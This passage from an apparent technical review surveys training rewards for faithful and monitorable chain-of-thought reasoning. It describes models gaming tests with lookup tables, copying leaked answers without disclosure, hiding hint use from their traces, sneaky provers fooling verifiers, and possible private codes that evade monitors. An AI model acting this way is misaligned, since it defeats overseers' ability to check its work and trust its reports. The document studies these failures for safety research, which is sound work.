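The RLCR model keeps most of the gain without the analysis, and can usually state a reasonable confidence straight after its answer. The analysis therefore does not fully explain where the number comes from. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues sampled several analyses of the same answer and found that the stated confidence usually varied little. They take this as a sign of consistency, but it is also what one would expect if the number were already determined before the model wrote the analysis.

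Swapping the analysis for one that says the opposite would help to separate these explanations. If an experimenter replaces "both paragraphs confirm the date" with "neither paragraph gives the date", the stated confidence should drop from 0.9 if the model is using what it wrote and stay the same if it isn't.

RLCR doesn't reward the model for explaining how it got the answer. A model that copies answers from a leaked key could state a confidence of 0.95 and be right 95% of the time. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its trace would be unfaithful if it never mentioned the key.

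### Rewards for not answering

A model can refuse to answer instead of stating its confidence as a number. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If refusals and wrong answers both received −1, GRPO would give them the same advantage, so training could not favor one over the other.

An answer that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above 0.5. This reward is the same as RLCR's with the confidence q restricted to 0 or 1. At q = 1, RLCR gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and at q = 0 it gives 0 either way. The table compares expected rewards for answering, with RLCR at the correct confidence.

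| Chance of being right | Correctness only | TruthRL | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.09 |

In the last row, a model trained with TruthRL should refuse, while one trained with RLCR should answer and state a confidence of 0.3. The user can then decide whether 30% is good enough, as it may be for a question about a film but not for one about a drug dose. With TruthRL, the developer makes that decision in advance. If the penalty for a wrong answer is w instead of 1, the threshold becomes w/(1 + w), so a penalty of 3 would make the model refuse unless it is at least 75% sure. Gui and colleagues' FaithRL instead derives the threshold from the starting model's error rate.

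Rewarding refusals carries a risk that RLCR avoids. If a model gives three wrong answers and one refusal early in training, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and the refusal gets +1.73. *KARL* (2026) points out that a refusal gets a positive advantage in such a group whenever it earns more than a wrong answer, however small the difference. If the model gives few right answers to offset this, it can learn to refuse everything. Every reward is then the same, so learning stops. A model trained with RLCR can lower its confidence and keep answering, so it may still discover right answers.

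This collapse isn't inevitable. In *TruthRL*, refusals during training rose on one group of questions and fell on another, as they should with a useful refusal reward. Gui and colleagues also trained models with TruthRL without a collapse. *KARL* and *TIAR* (2026) replace the fixed scheme with one that adapts to what the model can currently answer.

A refusal rate alone can't show whether the model has become better at recognising what it doesn't know. An experimenter can check by making it answer the questions it refused. If it gets most of them wrong, the refusals reflect gaps in its knowledge. If it gets them right about as often as the questions it didn't refuse, training has only taught it to say "I don't know" more often.

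## Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on and others can follow

CIR measures how much the answer depends on the trace, and SR measures whether a reader can get the answer from the trace alone. These measures come closer to what people want from written reasoning than brevity, use of a single language or well-calibrated confidence, because a trace can have all three and still be unrelated to the answer. A program can compute CIR and SR for each rollout, so a designer can also use them as rewards.

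### CIR and SR as rewards

Yu and colleagues added one of the two scores at a time to the outcome reward:

R = r_outcome + α · SR  or  R = r_outcome + β · CIR

Training needs a score for every rollout, so they reduced the work needed to compute CIR and SR. For CIR, they cut the trace at every tenth of its length instead of after every token. SR requires GPT-4o-mini to read each trace with and without the question, so they sampled four rollouts per prompt instead of eight. They tried several weights and got the best results with α = β = 1.

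At that weight, a clear trace counts as much as a right answer. Suppose a group of four contains every combination.

| Answer | Trace sufficient? | Reward, α = 1 | Advantage | Reward, α = 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 2 | +1.41 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| Right | No | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| Wrong | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | No | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |

With α = 1, a right answer after a vague trace earns the same reward as a wrong answer after a clear one. The CIR reward avoids this tie on tasks with all-or-nothing scoring, because CIR stays below 1 in practice.

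Either reward generally raised both measures, and final accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only training. The outcome-only model seemed slightly more accurate than the CIR model at the end, so Yu and colleagues trained three more CIR models from different random seeds, with a weight of 0.8, and sampled eight responses per prompt. Final accuracy was again similar, though the outcome-only model had learned faster at first. They lacked the resources to repeat the SR runs, so there is less evidence that the SR reward leaves accuracy unchanged.

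Neither reward reliably helped on tasks that the model almost never solved. If all four answers are wrong, the outcome reward gives no signal, and differences in SR or CIR determine the whole update. The model can then learn to write clearer reasoning, but it gets no information about which answers are right.

A model could exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier would then have the question in both conditions and give the same answer. To check for this, Yu and colleagues measured the trained models with a stricter score, SR–, which also removes paraphrases of the question from the trace before the verifier receives it. SR– rose too, so copying the question doesn't explain the whole improvement.

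### Wrong working that drives the answer

The best new traces are much better than the old ones. On a task about rotating a matrix by 810 degrees, the outcome-only model described a general procedure but never wrote down the matrix. The CIR model wrote out the matrix, noted that 810 degrees is equivalent to a quarter turn, and gave the correct result.

Other examples are worse. The CIR model was asked how many ones are in the binary form of 102202527, which has seventeen. It wrote a binary number with eight ones and then counted sixteen. On another task, the model had to find the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with invented numbers, mostly three digits long, and answered 557.

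CIR can be high for such a trace, because the measure ignores whether the answer is right and no one could guess 557 from the question. Yu and colleagues found that both rewards made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common, but a higher count of calculations is weak evidence of better reasoning if the calculations are wrong. They also found that the rewards didn't preserve the variety of wording that supervised training on expert traces had produced.

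A model could raise CIR by writing a wrong answer first and then correcting it. In the earlier example, a paragraph of repeated addition for 6 × 8 had a CIR of 0.002 because the model knew the product from the start. Suppose it instead wrote that the product was 54 and corrected this to 48 in the last quarter. If the probability of 48 was 0.05 at the first three cuts, CIR would be 0.54, higher than the 0.40 for the useful list of primes. Yu and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but it is worth checking for when using the reward, and a sudden rise in early wrong answers would be a warning sign.

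### Closing the route around the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the reward unchanged and modify the update that follows it. The prompt can influence the answer through the trace or directly, because the model can still attend to the prompt when it writes the answer. They want training to strengthen the prompt's influence through the trace instead of its direct influence.

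They look for three properties in a faithful trace. It should be sufficient, meaning another model can predict the answer from the trace alone. It should be complete, meaning the prompt adds no information about the answer once the trace is known (I(x; o | z) ≈ 0 in the earlier notation). It should be necessary, meaning that changing the trace changes the answer.

To estimate the last two, Jia and colleagues compute gₜ, which measures how strongly a tiny change to the model's representation of token t would affect its loss on the answer. The trace's share of the total sensitivity is

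trace share = (sum of gₜ over the trace) / (sum of gₜ over prompt, trace and answer)

If the prompt contributes 2 units, the trace 6 and the answer 2, the trace's share is 0.6 and the prompt's is 0.2. A larger trace share suggests that the answer relies more on the reasoning, while a larger prompt share suggests that the model took a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models, using cases where the model's answer had changed after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Both shares and the sufficiency measure ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the trace, ranked the models in the wrong order. With only two models, though, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking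 them correctly.

They then tried four changes to the GRPO update. Sampling, rewards and advantages stay the same in all of them.

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens can't draw directly on the prompt |
| Gradient mask | They still can, but training doesn't reinforce that link |
| CoT Gradient | The model's weights change only through their effect on the trace's tokens |
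| FACT | Small adversarial changes to the model's representation of the prompt make the prompt less dependable |

The update mask computes the loss under different conditions from those in which the model wrote the response. The gradient mask avoids this mismatch. Both masks need a lot of memory for long texts, while CoT Gradient and FACT scale better.

### Visible shortcuts

Jia and colleagues first trained Gemma3-1B on arithmetic problems that came with a guess from a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely included them in its trace. All four changes made the guess appear in the trace more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

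A trace can contain the guessed number without acknowledging the professor. If the guess is 42 and the model writes "so the answer is 42", that counts as a mention. Jia and colleagues therefore also altered the guess, once in the prompt and once in the trace, and compared how much each edit shifted the answer. Under ordinary GRPO, the prompt increasingly determined the answer. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace had about as much influence as the prompt or more. This is stronger evidence than the number of mentions because the experimenters changed the text and measured the effect on the answer.

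In a second task, Gemma3-4B had to repair programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. Every version of the model learned to store the expected results in a lookup table. Nearly all the visible tests passed, but only about 32% of the hidden ones did. After training with ordinary GRPO or the gradient mask, the trace almost never showed the lookup table. After training with the other three methods, it often did. A 12-billion-parameter model behaved the same way.

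None of this stopped the cheating, since a program with a lookup table still earned the full reward. The benefit to a monitor is also smaller than it might seem, because the lookup table is visible in the final program. In one published example, the trace contains the table but describes it only as a corrected version. Visibility in the trace matters more when the answer doesn't reveal the cheating, as in the arithmetic task.

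The third experiment came closer to this. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only when testing it. CoT Gradient left accuracy unchanged on problems without hints, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as it did after ordinary GRPO. When it followed a hint, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the traces. Explicit mentions of the hint held steady during training with CoT Gradient but declined with ordinary GRPO.

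### Rewarding an honest account afterwards

A model can also make a decision first and explain it later. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues reward such explanations for naming what influenced the decision.

Their example is a question about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The experimenter then inserts a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The inserted word changed the decision, so a faithful explanation should mention it. If the decision had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is

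r = 1 if (the explanation mentions the insertion) = (the insertion changed the decision), and 0 otherwise

Cheah and colleagues' reward penalises a model for mentioning an insertion that didn't change the decision, as well as for omitting one that did. They also balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the decision. A model that always mentions the insertion therefore earns 0.5 on average, as does one that never mentions it.

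They evaluate the result with phi-CCT, a test from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). Phi-CCT is the correlation, across a dataset, between whether an insertion influenced the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A strategy that ignores which insertions are influential has an expected score of zero. If half the insertions are influential, a model that mentions 80% of those and 20% of the others scores 0.6.

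Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO. For random words such as "secretly", phi-CCT reached 0.536 and 0.404. For remarks such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, it rose from near zero to 0.664 and 0.607. On datasets outside the training set, it reached up to 0.691. The paper also reports these last three figures for its supervised baseline, so one set may be a copying error.

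In that baseline, the model became fairly good at answering yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its decision, but its explanations still tended to deny that the insertion mattered. Rewarding the model for disclosing the influence did lead it to do so.

The skill hardly transferred between types of insertion. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on personal opinions, but training it on personal opinions didn't transfer to random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues see this as a cautious strategy, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant.

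Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues determined before training which insertions affected the model's decision, and never updated these labels. If training changes the model so that "secretly" no longer affects its decision, an explanation that mentions the word still earns a higher reward. They acknowledge this and propose recomputing the labels at every step.

It is also unclear whether the model's explanations reflect how it made its decision or are sensible guesses, since anyone can see why "secretly" might suggest a selfish motive. A separate model could predict from the same question and decision whether the word had mattered. If it did as well as the first model, the explanations would not require special access to the first model's reasoning.

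### Helpful and sneaky provers

A designer can reward a model for reasoning that someone else can check, instead of testing whether the model depends on that reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In their game, a helpful prover is trained to write correct solutions that convince a verifier, a sneaky prover is trained to write wrong solutions that convince it, and the verifier, a smaller model, is trained to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

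In each round of training, the verifier first learns from solutions known to be correct or incorrect. The provers then train against it. Both are rewarded for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover's solution must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. In the next round, the verifier learns from the new solutions, including wrong ones that the previous verifier accepted, and the provers train against the updated verifier.

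If the task is to add the primes below 20, a sneaky prover in the first round might list all eight correctly but leave 19 out of the sum and give a total of 58. A weak verifier accepts the answer because the list is right. After training on such cases, the next verifier might give a low score to any total it can't follow. The helpful prover can still get a high score by writing the running totals 2, 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77, each of which takes one small addition to check.

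A weak verifier is useful because a strong one could solve the problem itself and ignore the prover's working. The sneaky prover supplies convincing wrong solutions that the verifier would otherwise rarely see. Kirchner and colleagues found that the training also helped people judge the helpful prover's solutions when they had limited time.

Rewarding legible solutions reduces accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues describe how training for correctness alone gives more right answers but makes the solutions harder to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid this loss of accuracy, which it calls the legibility tax. A solver trains only to be correct, and a translator turns its solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper reports stable training with no legibility tax.

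However, the translator has only the solver's written solution. If the solver copied its answer from a leaked key and wrote a false derivation, the translator could turn that derivation into clear prose without revealing that the answer was copied.

### Listeners who finish the reasoning

Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners (REMuL) tests a trace by having other models continue it. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran and colleagues cut a speaker model's trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three listener models get the question and each partial trace, finish the reasoning and give an answer. The speaker earns one point each time a listener's answer matches its own:

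r_match = number of matches, from 0 to 9

The reward doesn't depend on whether the shared answer is right. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,250 questions and tested them on four other sets of reasoning problems. In the table of averages for Qwen3-14B below, the last three columns measure how much the model's accuracy depends on having the whole trace, how much mistakes inserted in the trace affect it, and how easy a judge model finds the trace to read.

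| Training | Accuracy | Admits using hint | Needs whole trace | Sensitive to mistakes | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 | 93.2 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 | 91.1 |
| Matching only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 | 93.2 |
| REMuL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 | 94.1 |
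| Reward for admitting hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 | not reported |

Sivakumaran and colleagues found that matching improved every faithfulness measure, none of which was used as the reward, but lowered accuracy by about three points. Rewarding admissions directly increased admissions much more but worsened every other result in their table. That model had learned to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning.

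Some of these differences rest on few examples. One of the four test sets has only 120 questions, so REMuL's two-point gain in accuracy there amounts to two or three more right answers. The rate of admitting hints is based on even fewer cases, because it includes only those where a hint changed the answer. Results are more reliable on the largest set, which has 3,259 logic puzzles. Accuracy there rose from 32.6% to 35.7%, and the rate of admitting hints rose from 67.3% to 70.1%.

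The greater sensitivity to mistakes also has two possible explanations. Qwen3-14B may have come to rely more on its trace, or it may have become worse at catching errors. REMuL reduced the number of phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", which often come before a correction, from 4.37 to 3.70 per trace on one test set. A model that corrects the inserted mistake is using its trace well, yet it scores low on sensitivity to mistakes.

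Using several different listeners seems to matter. With three copies of Qwen3-14B as listeners, accuracy changed little, but much of the gain in admissions disappeared. With a single randomly chosen listener, most of the gains on both measures disappeared. Presumably, a speaker can more easily learn habits that suit one listener than habits that suit three.

### Why adding the rewards stalled learning

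When Sivakumaran and colleagues added a reward for correctness to the matching reward, the model improved at matching more slowly than with the matching reward alone and barely improved in correctness. Accuracy and admissions both finished below their starting levels. The researchers conclude that the two rewards conflict.

The weights may have contributed. The combined reward is

r = r_match + 3 · (1 if the answer is right, 0 otherwise)

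A wrong answer that every listener reaches earns 9, while a right answer with five matches earns 8, so the wrong one gets the higher advantage. This can easily happen on hard questions, where listeners tend to share the speaker's mistakes. A larger bonus for correctness would prevent it, so the result doesn't show that the two goals are incompatible. Yu and colleagues' CIR reward, which can't rank a wrong answer above a right one on tasks with all-or-nothing scoring, left final accuracy about the same.

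Sivakumaran and colleagues responded by separating the two kinds of training. They first train the speaker on the matching reward alone. They then fine-tune it on correct answers with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They compute the loss only on the answer tokens, so this second stage doesn't directly teach the model to write a different trace. The combined method, REMuL, recovered the lost accuracy while keeping over half of the improvement in faithfulness.

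The model lost some of its reliance on its whole trace in the second stage, from 0.483 after matching to 0.462. This makes sense, because fine-tuning the answer while ignoring the trace can teach the model to give the right answer even when its reasoning leads to a different one.

### What each reward assumes

As CIR and SR illustrate, a model's answer can depend on a trace that no one else can follow, and a trace may not affect the answer even if everyone can follow it. Each reward therefore works only under some assumption about how the model or its reader uses the trace.

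| Reward | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| CIR | Text that changes the answer is real reasoning | Invented numbers or a needless detour determine the answer |
| SR | The model reached its answer the way a reader would | The model decides first and writes a derivation afterwards |
| Self-explanation | Honesty about inserted words extends to other influences | The model reports a teacher's opinion but hides a leaked key |
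| Prover-verifier game | Reasoning that is easy to check is also how the model found the answer | A checkable proof accompanies a copied answer |
| Listener matching | Listeners rely on the trace | The question is easy enough for listeners to solve unaided |

Matching can reward reasoning that doesn't help the listeners. Rollout B rambles about the history of primes and then answers 77, but listeners who can add the primes themselves will still reach 77, so B could earn all nine points. SR handles this case better because the verifier also has to answer without the question. A designer who uses listeners could give them the question without any trace and subtract those matches from the score, so that the speaker earns reward only for matches that depended on its reasoning.

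A speaker could also earn the full reward by stating its answer in the first line, which every partial trace includes. The model trained with REMuL doesn't seem to have done this, because it came to depend more on the rest of its trace.

An experimenter can test whether a model follows its own readable trace by changing an intermediate result. Suppose a trace for 6 × 8 counts 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48. If the experimenter replaces 24 with 25 and lets the model continue from there, a model that relies on the running total should reach 49. If it writes 33 and 41 and then answers 48, the trace didn't produce the answer. If it corrects the error, the result is harder to interpret, so the experimenter has to read the continuation as well as the final number.

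### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings others

The models rewarded for admitting that they used hints came to rely less on their traces. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects systematically in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They trained models to do well on one test of faithfulness and then measured them on the others.

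In four of the tests, the experimenter edits the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless filler, or paraphrasing its beginning. The answer should change after the first three edits and stay the same after a paraphrase. A fifth test compares the prompt words that matter to the trace with those that matter to the answer. Sun and colleagues call all five tests contextual.

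They call the remaining test parametric because it edits the model's weights. The experimenter takes one step of the reasoning, trains the model to forget the knowledge in that step, and asks the question again. Suppose a model is asked what is good for health and chooses a spa trip because rest is healthy. If it still chooses the spa trip after unlearning that fact, the step probably didn't matter. The score is the share of steps that change the answer when unlearned.

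Sun and colleagues sampled several reasoning traces per question and used one test to pick the most and least faithful. They then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised training on the most faithful traces or direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. The questions came from two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA for science and LogiQA for logic.

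| Training target | Measured on | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to the trace | The other three edits, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| An edit to the trace | The other three edits, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| An edit to the trace | Unlearning, both datasets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Contextual tests, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Contextual tests, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

If training had no systematic effect on the other tests, about 36 of 72 would improve by chance, so the first row is weak evidence of transfer. Training on the unlearning test helped more consistently, although the last row leaves out Llama3.1-8B with supervised training. The average gains were small, 0.013 for supervised training and 0.020 for DPO, given that most of the tests have scales from −1 to 1.

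Training a model to do better on one test can make it do worse on another. Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes made it less stable under paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the mistake test favours sensitivity to changes in the trace, whereas the paraphrase test requires the model to ignore changes that don't affect the meaning. Ideally a model would react only to changes that affect the meaning, but training it to react to edits can easily make it react to harmless ones too. A similar problem could affect the CIR reward, which favours traces whose removal changes the answer but doesn't measure how the model responds to rewording.

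Accuracy mostly didn't fall. It rose by 6 to 8 points on OpenBookQA and barely changed on LogiQA. REMuL's matching reward, by contrast, lowered accuracy when used alone, but the methods and tasks differ too much to say why. Sun and colleagues trained on fixed pairs of traces because most of the tests are too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what a model would do if it could keep searching for ways to raise one of these scores.

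The unlearning test is the most promising training target in Sun and colleagues' results, but it is impractical for many reasoning tasks. Researchers can make a model unlearn that rest is good for health, but making it unlearn the number 19 in one sum could damage its arithmetic in general. Sun and colleagues therefore used only multiple-choice questions.

They also combined models trained on different tests by adding together the changes to their weights. With Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, training on shortened traces raised the score for that test from 0.12 to 0.15. Combining that model with one trained on filler raised the score to 0.38, but the paraphrase score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from its ideal of zero. The combined model may have benefited from both kinds of training, or the sum may simply have been a larger change in much the same direction. Scaling up the changes from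 one model alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

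## Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Checking whether the output matches a listener's answer is a weak test of a trace when the listener could have solved the question alone. A stricter test is how much easier the output is to predict with the trace than without it. Conditional mutual information measures this improvement on average, counting only what the trace adds to the prompt. For "What is 6 × 8?", the output is easy to predict from the prompt alone, so no trace can add much.

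### Scoring a single trace

GRPO needs a score for each rollout, not an average. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, get one by comparing each trace with the others in its group. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, uses the same score:

rᵢ = [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ] / |oᵢ|

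The first term is the log-probability of the output under its own trace. The second is the log of the output's average probability under all n traces in the group, including its own. Dividing by |oᵢ|, the output's length in tokens, keeps long outputs from getting larger rewards just because they have more tokens to predict.

Suppose a group has two rollouts and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.9 under its own trace and 0.5 under the other, the average is 0.7 and the score is ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.25. If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is 0, because the output is equally likely under either trace. If the probability is 0.5 under its own trace and 0.9 under the other, the score is ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ −0.34.

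The score needs no correct answers, labels or judge. GRPO already samples the group, so the extra work is computing the probability of each output given each trace, or 256 probabilities for a group of 16.

Here is the score for the four primes rollouts, with invented probabilities and each answer treated as one token.

| Rollout | Answer | Probability after A's trace | After B's | After C's | After D's | Score |
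|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lists and adds) | 77 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| B (rambles) | 77 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| C (counts 1 as a prime) | 78 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| D (forgets 19) | 58 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.32 |

Unlike the outcome reward, this score separates A from B. But the two wrong answers score highest, because the score doesn't depend on correctness and is higher for outputs that few other traces lead to. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the score and add it to a reward for the task.

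### What an informative trace can leave out

A monitor usually wants to know one thing about the output, such as whether a program cheats. Call this property Y. Anwar and colleagues define uplift as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the trace and the prompt, minus its accuracy with the prompt alone, and prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

If the trace carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the uplift can't exceed √0.04, or 20 percentage points. The reward doesn't target this quantity directly, though. It targets the information about the whole output, which splits into two parts:

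I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The monitor needs the first part, and the second is everything else the trace reveals about the output. For example, a trace that lists the variable names makes a program easier to predict but doesn't reveal whether it cheats, so it raises only the second part. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that if training only adds information to traces, no property of the output becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, and at least one becomes easier. But reinforcement learning can also remove text from traces, and a real monitor can misread a trace that contains all the information it needs.

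### Training on prediction alone

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the score in a separate stage that follows ordinary training and has no task reward. The team modified the method in three ways to focus training on weak traces and limit its effect on behaviour.

The training concentrates on the least informative traces. Within each group, it lowers every score above the 75th percentile to that percentile, so making an already informative trace more so earns no extra reward. This matters for monitoring because a model whose reasoning is clear in nine traces out of ten can still hide something in the tenth. Training on the plain average instead lowered the ratings in every comparison. For a compressed model on GPQA-Diamond, the average rating fell by 0.10 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the rating of the worst of four traces fell by 0.13.

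A second change limits how far training can alter the output that follows a given trace. Without a limit, the model could invent a private code in which, say, a cheerful opening means that the program will cheat. The method measures the change with the χ² divergence from the starting model:

χ² = Σₒ (π_new(o | x, z) − π_old(o | x, z))² / π_old(o | x, z)

Suppose a trace used to lead to 77 with probability 0.9 and to 58 with probability 0.1. Changing those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.11, while changing them to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 1.78. The designer sets a budget ε, between 0.4 and 1 in the main experiments, and the penalty grows when the divergence exceeds this budget. The model can still write different traces, but the penalty discourages it from changing what an existing trace leads to.

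The method also applies the gradient from the prediction score only to the trace's tokens, and the gradient from the divergence penalty only to the output's tokens. Training therefore has to raise the score by changing what the model writes in its trace.

A model can therefore improve its score in two ways. If it writes a derivation of a sorting algorithm and then returns stored test results, it can start describing the stored results, or it can start sorting. The objective rewards both changes equally, so a higher score can mean either that the model now reveals what it does or that it now does something else.

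### Recovering what compression removed

To measure how much monitorability a length penalty removes, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 steps using the gated length penalty from Li and colleagues. The training questions came from the science set GPQA-main. GPT-5.6-Luna then rated the traces for legibility and coverage using the prompt from Emmons and colleagues. The combined rating is √(legibility × coverage), again from 0 to 4.

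The team then ran the recovery stage, also on GPQA-main, and tested the model on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, and 60 AIME problems. These are the results with a budget of 1.

| Test | Rating before compression | After compression | After recovery | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 3.657 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 3.908 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
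| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 3.685 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

For the worst of four traces per question, the stage recovered 60.8%, 41.2% and 29.8% of the loss. GPQA-Diamond is normally a subset of GPQA-main, so the other two rows are better evidence of transfer to new questions. Both improved, though less than GPQA-Diamond.

The percentages make the changes look larger than they are. Compression cut the median GPQA-Diamond trace from 881 tokens to 261, yet its rating fell by only 0.31 points. Accuracy fell more on hard problems, dropping from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME before recovery raised it to 64.2%.

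Part of the recovery also comes from the model writing longer traces. The team had saved a copy of the model after 100 steps of compression, when its traces were about as long as the recovered model's, so the two can be compared at similar length.

| Test | Compressed for 100 steps: tokens / rating | Compressed for 200 steps, then recovered: tokens / rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 367 / 3.617 | 384 / 3.657 |
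| MMLU-Pro | 115 / 3.910 | 119 / 3.908 |
| AIME | 1,583 / 3.734 | 1,637 / 3.685 |

At similar lengths, the recovered model does slightly better on GPQA-Diamond, the same on MMLU-Pro and slightly worse on AIME. A developer could therefore have got similar ratings and length by stopping the compression earlier. The recovery stage makes more sense for a model that is already over-compressed. It may also help the weakest traces, since the worst-of-four rating on GPQA-Diamond was 3.44 after recovery and 3.34 after 100 steps of compression.

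Starting the recovery from the 100-step model restored more of the loss, but recovering more still meant keeping less of the token savings. A budget of 1 recovered 74.6% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond and kept 37.5% of the token savings, while a budget of 0.5 recovered 58.9% and kept 76.8%. Applying the same training to the original, uncompressed model raised its GPQA-Diamond rating only from 3.79 to 3.84 and lengthened the median trace by 44%.

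In two further experiments, models that had learned to conceal cheating or product defects received similar training. The training made them behave more honestly and made their remaining deception easier to detect.

### Predicting unsafe responses

Ratings so close to the maximum can't show much improvement, so a prediction task is more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, without safety labels. The researchers then cut its traces at the end of each sentence, let the model continue from there, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Two monitors had to predict the label from the request and the partial trace.

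The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses. Guessing scores 50%, no matter how rare unsafe responses are. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations instead of its text.

| Requests | Unsafe responses | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
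| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

SORRY-Bench gives the clearest evidence, because the model's behaviour hardly changed there and both monitors still gained about five points. On the other two sets, the model also became safer, which may have made its responses easier to classify. Before training, the probe beat both monitors, so the model's activations held information about the coming response that the monitors weren't getting from the text. After training, the monitors came close to the probe's original accuracy, but they still misjudged at least a quarter of the cases on this measure, which is too many for a monitor working alone.

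### Longer traces with thinner reasoning

If the trace predicts the output better, more of its steps might also affect the output. The team checked this with a version of Du and colleagues' test for consequential steps, sampling continuations before and after each span of about eight sentences.

| Model and questions | Traces with a consequential span | Consequential share of all spans | Sentences per trace |
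|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, anecdotes | 15% → 18% | 7.3% → 4.3% | 33 → 61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, anecdotes with a hint | 24% → 32% | 8.6% → 5.9% | 35 → 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 41.9% → 45.5% | 29.0% → 27.7% | 71 → 115 |
| The same model after compression | 37.4% → 41.9% | 26.4% → 30.7% | 24 → 35 |

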